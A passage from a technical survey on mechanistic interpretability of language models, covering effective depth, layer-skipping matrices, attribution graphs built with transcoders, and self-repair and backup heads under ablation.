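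This inference goes further than the evidence supports. A problem's difficulty grade is only a proxy for the number of steps it needs, and even on MQuAKE the score averages over several positions in the answer, which could hide extra work at one token. The matrix behind the score can also overstate how much depth a model uses. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the effects of skipping layers suggested that the model was using much more of its depth, but closer inspection showed that little had changed except at the last one or two tokens before the answer. Small models that they trained on arithmetic from scratch did use more layers for later steps in the few examples they inspected.

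In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly, using short family stories in which the model had to combine between 2 and 10 relationships and name the resulting relationship in a single token. In Llama 3.1 8B and some of the other larger models, the logit lens began to give correct answers several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also swapped activations between versions of a story that differed in one relationship. In longer stories, information about that relationship generally began moving to other tokens at an earlier layer.

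Fine-tuning on the stories made the differences clearer, especially when it changed all of a model's weights. But those models lost their general ability to model language, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary models use depth.

The two studies measured different things. An answer can become readable at a later layer without any change in how strongly the layers affect one another. Still, the family stories are good evidence against the broad claim that models use the same depth for every problem.

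### Other sizes, training methods and architectures

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Effective depth is a loose term for the part of a network that does more than refine a nearly finished prediction. Hu and colleagues placed its end at the layer where contributions switch from erasing the residual stream's contents to strengthening them. They also tried two definitions based on the logit lens: the layer where the divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3. The table shows the results on GSM8K, as a share of all layers, for the models before instruction tuning.

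| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Divergence halved | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues describe effective depth, as a share of a model's layers, as stable across model sizes, with a mild upward trend on the logit-lens measures. They also found no consistent increase on harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. The definition of effective depth matters more than model size, since the same 7B model scores 43% under one definition and 89% under another. By the divergence rule, one reasoning model's share was 0.07 on GSM8K and at least 0.75 on the other two tasks. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. None of the three measures captures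 dependence between layers, although the layer-skipping matrices in the same study did show weaker effects in the second half of the network at every model size.

Late layers may have weak effects because the residual stream keeps growing as layers add to it. Each new contribution is then a smaller share of the total, and removing it hardly changes the next layer's input. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 to 32 layers and found that deeper ones had larger final streams and lower "causal scores". The causal score averages the layer-skipping matrix instead of taking maxima, but it also divides by the square root of the number of layers, which alone would lower the score by 39% between 12 and 32 layers. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that individual layers affect one another less in deeper models.

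The growth of the stream is probably not the whole explanation either. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested a method that limits this growth by scaling down the input to later layers, and it produced a lower depth score than ordinary training. Starting with a shallow model and repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers during training did raise the score. The finished models had the same architecture as the ordinary one, so the training procedure alone can change how much of the network builds on late layers.

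How far the effects spread also depends on the architecture. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 32-layer models of about 400 million parameters with different ways of passing information between layers. Excluding the first quarter of layers from the count, they measured the share of layer pairs in which skipping the earlier layer changed the later layer's contribution by more than 0.45. This share was about 1% in a standard transformer, 7% with hyper-connections, which replace the residual stream with several parallel ones, and 16% when each layer could take its own mixture of all earlier layers' outputs. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs, so results from Llama and Qwen may not carry over to newer models.

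The pattern extends beyond text. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) examined 26 protein models from seven families, which treat amino acids as tokens. Many of these models fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, so there are no future tokens to measure. For these, Siji and colleagues skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect on masked tokens at other positions. Late layers again had weak effects, and in the ESM2 family the contrast with earlier layers became sharper as the models grew from 35 million to 15 billion parameters. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, the weakest effects were mostly in the early layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly bring sequence and structure into a common form before the main computation.

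### Reading a cascade matrix

A row of the propagated matrix gives a layer's reach, meaning how many later layers change when it is removed, as well as how strongly each one changes. This is close to Wimsatt and Schank's count of downstream nodes, but adds a strength for each. The local matrix is closer to a measure of breadth, because it includes only effects on layers that directly use the missing layer's output. Neither matrix gives the number of steps between two layers, which requires tracing individual paths. Both can miss dependence when other components compensate for the missing layer.

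A strong effect may come from later layers reacting to any disturbance of that size at that point, rather than from the loss of what the layer computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers. They replaced a block's output with its mean, then compared the damage with that from an equally large disturbance whose values they had shuffled between dimensions. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled version did almost exactly the same damage. The test did find a difference in DeiT-Small, an ordinary transformer, where some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones.

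Kousar and Zia measured accuracy rather than changes in later layers, but a cascade matrix needs the same control. The layer-skipping studies of language models don't include this control, so part of the contrast between early and late layers could reflect how sensitive the network is to disturbance at different depths.

Even with that control, the matrix would not identify what a later layer had used, because each layer's contribution mixes the outputs of many heads and thousands of neurons. In GPT-2 small, for example, a matrix could show that layer 5 depends on layer 4, but not that this is partly because a previous-token head feeds an induction head.

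## What do attribution graphs show about how many steps a computation takes?

Skipping a layer shows only which later layers change. For one prompt at a time, an attribution graph can show what those layers were using and how many steps came in between. Its nodes are features instead of layers, and its arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the prediction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a widely copied version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model.

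In one example, the small model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". The graph has a separate path from each of the three words that supply these letters. The features for "Analytics" affect the output mostly through intermediate features: some for an A as the second letter, some for "DA" followed by any letter, and some for "DAG".

### Building the graph

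Contributions are hard to trace through an ordinary MLP because the effect of one input depends on all the others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, whereas a feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes to only one layer's MLP output. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token on average. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

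This is too inaccurate for explaining a particular prediction, so they build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Keep its attention patterns (where each head attends) and its normalisation factors (the numbers that rescale the residual stream before each layer) fixed at the values from this run.
2. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. The corrected version now gives exactly the same output as the original.
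3. Draw a node for every active feature, token embedding, error term and likely next token.
4. Draw an edge from each source to each later target, equal to the source's activation times a weight. The weight adds up every linear route from the source to the target, whether it stays in the residual stream or passes through attention heads.

A source's contribution to its target is its activation multiplied by the weight between them, so an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether a feature activates, so a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

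### The influence matrix

An edge measures only direct influence. To include indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's inputs so that they sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source. *A*² then contains the influence of two-edge paths, *A*³ that of three-edge paths, and so on. The total is

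*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix.

Consider a graph with one embedding E, two features F1 and F2, and an output. F1 gets all its input from E. F2 gets half from E and half from F1. The output gets 0.25 from F1 and 0.75 from F2. F1's direct influence on the output is 0.25, and its influence through F2 is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, for a total of 0.625. The full matrix *B* is:

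| Target | From E | From F1 | From F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Three paths lead from E to the output. The one through F1 alone has a strength of 0.25, the one through F2 alone has 0.375, and the one through both has 0.375. The first two have two edges and the third has three, so the average path length, weighted by strength, is 2 × 0.625 + 3 × 0.375 = 2.375.

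Ameisen and colleagues mainly use the output's row of *B*, to decide which nodes to prune. But the columns are more useful for studying entrenchment, because each column contains one node's influence on everything after it. Leaving out the output, F1's column adds up to 0.5 and F2's to 0. This sum is a graded version of Wimsatt and Schank's count of downstream nodes that weights each dependent by how much of its input came through the source. The average length of the same paths is a measure of dependency depth. From F1 to the output, it is (0.25 × 1 + 0.375 × 2) / 0.625 = 1.6 edges.

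Because the inputs are scaled, such a score counts a feature that barely activates as much as one that activates strongly. Taking absolute values also removes the difference between support and suppression. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, their shares in *A* are 56% and 44%, but removing the first source would turn the feature off, and removing the second would make it five times as strong. *B* therefore adds together paths that cancel each other in the model.

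The column sum also depends on how finely the transcoder divides its features. Suppose it splits F2 into two features, each with F2's mix of inputs and half its effect on the output. F1's influence on the output stays at 0.625, but its column sum doubles from 0.5 to 1. Such splitting does happen. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also tended to become more specific as the transcoder got larger. Weighting each dependent by its own influence on the output would make the column sum less sensitive to splitting.

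### Path length depends on the units

On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The model and prompt were the same, so the difference came entirely from the choice of features.

Much of the path length in per-layer transcoder graphs comes from features that repeat from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made entirely of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features in layer 1, which could write directly to all later layers.

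Whether this path should count as seven steps depends on the question being asked. The residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so a model may have to keep strengthening information for later layers to use it. No step in such a chain computes anything new, but damage at any step could interrupt the signal. The cross-layer graph also omitted a less repetitive interaction that appeared in the per-layer graph, where the "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other.

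Cross-layer transcoder training also favours short paths. It penalises each feature according to its activation and the norm of its concatenated output vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has only twice the norm of one that writes to a single layer at the same strength, because the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Using one early feature for several layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than activating a new feature in each.

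*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the consequences on a small hand-built network. The network's first layer checks whether the inputs in each of two pairs differ, and its second layer combines the two results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly but computed the final answer straight from the inputs, so a two-step circuit appeared as two one-step circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, a real language model, the cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction to the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders the contribution built up steadily over the layers. Nobody knows the model's true circuits, so this comparison can't show which kind of transcoder is right.

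This bias makes some findings about depth hard to interpret. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye et al., 2026) found that features in the last layers which help select the output language take input directly from early features and token embeddings, so they are apparently only a few steps from the input despite the many layers in between. The models may work this way, but a cross-layer transcoder could also give this result by skipping intermediate steps.

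Per-layer transcoders can also get the dependencies wrong. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one repeated point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that detected that entire point and produced all of its outputs. On that point, each output appeared to depend on three inputs when it depended on only one. Training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs largely removed the memorised feature. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

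The number of steps isn't completely arbitrary, though. Ameisen and colleagues show why a network made of thresholded features can't add two numbers in one step. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it activates on both of the first two problems, it must also activate on at least one of the last two, even though neither sums to 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate step. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, this step consists of "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

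Other work on addition found that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by trigonometry. A review of replications from several laboratories, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, notes that attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure. Transcoders may break it into many lookup features, so a description based on the helix could give a different number of steps for the same addition.

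### Do the graphs predict the effects of ablation?

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much downstream features changed. The Spearman rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. Influence was also better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output at predicting how much removing the feature would change the output, so the indirect paths contain useful information.

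The correlation of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks because the experiments kept attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly guarantees agreement on the direct effects of one feature on another. Predicting indirect effects is a harder test of the graph, but the correlation combines both kinds.

Another test compared how the original model and its replacement responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but their normalised squared error was about 0.4. This error grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable for long chains, which are the ones that matter most for measuring depth.

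### Errors and inactive features

Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens. On one prompt about patent examiners, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

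Errors also bias the average path length downwards, because the average counts only paths that start at an embedding, and longer paths lose more of their strength to errors. If errors supply 20% of every node's input, a two-edge path keeps 0.8² = 64% of its strength and a seven-edge path keeps 0.8⁷ = 21%. The bias is probably larger for per-layer transcoders, which have a lower replacement score, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one, 3.7 versus 2.3.

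A less accurate transcoder can have a better replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. It had more active features per token, so its graph had more paths to count.

Attribution graphs also leave out features that aren't active on the prompt, although the model's behaviour can depend on those features staying off. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and don't appear in the graph, so the name features seem to have fewer dependents than they do.

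Ablation can also switch features on or off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often this happens in small Pythia models. Its sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Across five pairs of adjacent layers, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. On average, features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. An ordinary attribution graph omits the features that switched on.

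To fix this, Li adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including inactive ones, and then chooses the top features again. On one pair of layers, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would score 1. But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model, they predicted its choice of singular or plural verbs less accurately than the ordinary graph's activations did. The features that entered or left the top set implied a larger change than the model made. In autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change. Many of the sudden gains and losses therefore come from the autoencoder's selection rule and don't reflect equally large changes in the model.

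### From one prompt to all prompts

The review of replications calls attribution graphs "execution traces". They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Generative entrenchment is a property of a whole system, so a score for it would have to combine graphs from many prompts.

Researchers can average the graphs or use global weights, which don't depend on the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders partly for this purpose. In a cross-layer transcoder, the global weight between two features is the dot product of the later feature's input direction with the sum of everything the earlier feature writes before the later feature's layer. This weight resembles the connections between attention heads that Elhage and colleagues computed from model weights.

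The main problem is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that never activate together. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights in the 18-layer model, a significant proportion connected features that never activated together in about 150 million tokens. Counting a feature's dependents from raw global weights would include many connections the model may never use.

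Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying each weight by E[*aₛaₜ*] / E[*aₜ*], where *aₛ* and *aₜ* are the activations of the source and target and E is an average over many tokens. If the two are never active together, the result is zero. The correction makes many more of the strongest connections interpretable. But it can give a tiny weight a high rank because the features it connects are often active together, and it removes a connection through which one feature reliably suppresses another. Global weights also leave out everything that passes through attention.

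Ameisen and colleagues got their best results on a narrow task. When they included only features active on two-digit addition, most of the connections between features made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from lookup features for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. A graph of a single problem would normally show only one of these inputs.

### Adding attention to the graph

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. This hides the induction mechanism, in which a previous-token head helps a later head find the right position. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph connects "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out how the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" directed attention there, so the path would look shorter than it is and *B* would understate the entrenchment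 of the previous-token heads.

The same thing happened when Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The original graph traced the answer to features for tokens following "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. This works because the score is a product of the two positions' vectors, each of which is approximately a sum of features. In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features. These seemed to come from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, although error nodes hid the details. The apparently single connection from the option to the answer therefore involved several steps.

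This method makes the influence matrix harder to apply. If a pair of features contributes 6 to an attention score, removing either one removes all 6, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them, but *A* assumes that contributions add up. Two transcoder features many layers apart can also be connected through an enormous number of sequences of heads, so Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, and drew edges only between adjacent layers. Every path from the input to the output then has the same number of edges, so path length can't measure depth. Contributions that pass through MLPs are also no longer linear.

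Other groups have developed alternatives. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs of Qwen3-1.7B made by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. These graphs have separate nodes for attention and list the feature pairs that explain where each node attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space where a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable parts.

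### Graphs built from neurons

Using the model's own neurons as nodes also avoids a transcoder's distortions. Researchers had mostly assumed that this would take far too many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for Llama 3.1 8B to choose between singular and plural verbs almost as well as the full model, with all other MLP neurons set to their averages. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs, after a final projection mixes the neurons together. Using the neurons before that projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

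The connections are much less sparse. Starting with 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. That is an average of 100 outgoing edges per neuron, so the number of dependents counted for each neuron would vary greatly with the cutoff for including an edge. The researchers also found that choosing edges by their direct effects gave more accurate circuits than choosing them by their total effects, which include paths through other neurons.

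For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", their method found 257 important neurons in Llama. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including ones for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin". The groups matched those in an earlier transcoder-based graph of Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group made Llama name the capital of a different state, which is good evidence for an intermediate step. Suppressing each of the other groups also changed the top answer, except for the group representing the general idea of a state. The agreement between two models and two kinds of units suggests that broad steps, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin, are more robust than a count of edges, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect.

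Transcoder features and neurons also overlap more than this contrast implies. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found many features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. In the last third of the layers, these features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one, which had about 38%.

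The remaining features varied more between training runs. In one comparison of transcoders with about 32,000 features, those with a close match in a second run accounted for 30% of activations, and most of these also matched neurons. With a million features, the share fell to 14%. Features that match neurons are also less common in early layers, where they made up at most a third of the graph's nodes. If early features vary between runs as much as the others did, measurements of entrenchment will be least repeatable in early layers, which have the most later computation depending on them.

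## Why can removing a part understate how much depends on it?

Suppose a model needs some piece of information to answer a question, and either of two attention heads, A and B, can supply it. B does nothing while A is working but takes over if A is missing. A third head, N, never affects the answer. If the model scores 1 when the information arrives and 0 when it doesn't, ablation gives these results:

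| Heads removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| N | 1 | 0 |
| A and N | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

Heads A, B and N all look useless when ablated one at a time, because removing any one of them causes no loss. Only joint ablation, which removes several components at once, distinguishes B from N. The interaction between two components is the loss from removing both minus the losses from removing each alone. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for A and B, and 0 for A and N.

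Self-repair is the general term for other components compensating for an ablated one within the same forward pass (a single run of the network on an input). The weights don't change, so the network isn't learning.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measuring each head on its own, however carefully, can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. In the paper's construction, the output contains the term *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *b* is the backup's activation and *q* is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it isn't. When *q* is 1, the term equals 1 whatever the value of *b*, so neither removing the backup nor nudging its activation changes the output. An irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as the backup. When *q* is 0, the term equals *b*, so it depends entirely on the backup.

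### The indirect-object circuit

Most of what researchers know about backups comes from one task, indirect-object identification, in which a model has to continue a sentence like "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers score the model by its margin, which is the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

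*Interpretability in the Wild* traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of its first appearance. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers three name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.

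The three name movers make the largest positive contributions to the answer, so removing them all should have greatly reduced the margin, but it fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, now had the most direct influence on the output. Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers in the intact model.

The researchers guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that a network with backups performs better.

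### Early measurements of self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and, one layer at a time, replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

The study compared each layer's direct effect, meaning what it adds directly to the top answer's logit, with the total effect of ablating it. The total effect should usually be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of an input, but in most layers it was smaller. When attention layer 18 was removed, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70%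 of the lost logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head, and the prediction improved.

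Some of the repair comes from normalisation. Before producing its output, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions have a larger effect on the output. On the tokens where a head had its largest direct effect, this rescaling alone offset about 30% of that effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

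Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. This would count against the idea that compensation by other heads explains why removing single previous-token heads hardly affected Xu's 124-million-parameter model. But they measured only the repair of direct contributions to the output, and a previous-token head works mainly by supplying other heads' keys. McGrath and colleagues similarly could not tell whether the layer that took over also replaced the information that other layers had been getting from the missing one.

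### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding backups. The researcher first chooses a primary set *S* of components already known to matter. The method then ablates every other head *u* twice, once with *S* in place and once with *S* removed, and scores it by how much its effect grows:

growth(*u*) = *E*(*u*, with *S* removed) − *E*(*u*, with *S* in place)

*E* measures how much ablating *u* changes the model's output. It is the variance of the change in logits across tokens, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it, averaged over prompts. The variance ignores any shift that is equal across all logits, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head scores zero if its effect is the same in both conditions, however important it is.

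The score is closely related to interactions. With three or more components, there are also higher-order interactions, each of which is the part of a joint effect that the smaller groups don't account for. The effect of removing *u* once *S* is gone equals the joint effect of removing *S* and *u* minus the effect of removing *S* alone. Terms that don't involve *u* cancel, leaving *u*'s own effect plus its interactions with every non-empty subset of *S*. For a primary set of three heads, there are seven such interactions: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way. The method captures only their sum, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

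Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. They used the three name movers as the primary set and replaced removed outputs with zeros. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each alone | Loss from removing all together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as predicted from the individual ablations. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint loss.

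Even then, the model kept about half of its margin, so the eight backups explain only part of the compensation. Removing the name movers eliminated a direct contribution of 2.52. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. One of the negative name movers probably accounts for much of this second gain. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that this head lowered the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but raised it by 0.27 after the name movers were removed.

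Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 remaining heads by growth and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Growth scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard importance score computed on the intact model and 0.758 for *E* measured only after removing the name movers. When the primary set was three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on disturbing the model.

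The AUC makes the method look more precise than it is, since only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups. Ranking heads in the intact model by how strongly the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93. The intact model therefore does contain clues about which heads are backups. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that treat each head separately.

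To check that the top-ranked heads carried out repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the known backups were fixed instead and 0.27 when random heads were.

The list of known backups is questionable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they look more like ordinary contributors than dormant backups. The effects of other backups did change, including one that grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

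No other circuit has a list of known backups to test against. Gong and colleagues instead compared each head's growth with the harm caused by holding that head fixed, using four kinds of primary set and three prompt formats for each. The two were positively correlated in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is therefore much better supported for finding name-mover backups than backups in general.

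### Backups or counterweights?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a backup that seems to switch on when a part is removed was usually active all along. They asked four chat models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then varied the signal from these neurons instead of deleting them. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between.

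A dormant backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough, then rise. In most cases, the contributions of later components instead followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × dose

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the signal more as the signal gets stronger. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like repair. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

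The main experiment covers only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in this experiment. This does not necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's result, because reversing a neuron's signal need not shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

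In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten of the heads that retrieve the name in GPT-2 XL on the indirect-object task, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads known to suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 logits of this by suppressing it less, and normalisation accounted for about 0.14. The remaining 0.51 came from all other components, which could include both backups for the removed heads and more components that normally suppress the name.

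The amount of repair also depended on model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads contributing 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M fully compensated, while Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38. Large models do have backups. In a separate test on the 12B model, stopping selected heads from responding increased the harm by about 0.30. But the total direct contribution of all the remaining heads, excluding the known suppressors, rose by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may partly cancel, but they have not tested this. On this task at least, single ablations are most misleading in small models such as Pythia-410M, one of the two models in which Stecher and colleagues tracked features through training.

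Counterweights also complicate what counts as a dependent. If a head suppresses the predicted name less when a name mover is removed, it must depend, directly or indirectly, on the name mover's output. An ablation cascade would therefore count the head as affected. But the weaker suppression also reduces the measured harm from the removal, which would lower the name mover's reliance score.

### When the unit has to be a set

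In the example with heads A and B, neither head is entrenched, because the model can lose either one without harm. But the pair can be heavily entrenched, because many later components may need the information the two heads supply. In Wimsatt and Schank's theory, redundancy lowers the entrenchment of single parts in this way without making their function less important.

If the theory carries over to networks, further training could change A or B but not both. Once one had lost the function, the other would be essential and should become harder to change. Researchers who tracked only A might see it change and wrongly conclude that entrenchment has no effect. They would need to track both parts and check whether at least one still supplied the information.

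Finding the right set is difficult because GPT-2 small has more than nine quadrillion possible sets of eleven heads, too many to test. Conditional co-ablation avoids this search, but only if the researcher already knows part of the set. *Interpretability in the Wild* used a greedy search, adding one head at a time, to look for sets whose removal affected the whole model and the 26-head circuit differently. For some sets, the resulting margins differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. These sets usually mixed heads with different roles, so a researcher would be unlikely to guess them.

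Larger sets also tend to look more entrenched because they contain more of the network. A fair measure would use the smallest set whose removal eliminates the function and compare it with random sets of the same size from the same layers.

### How ablation can overstate dependence

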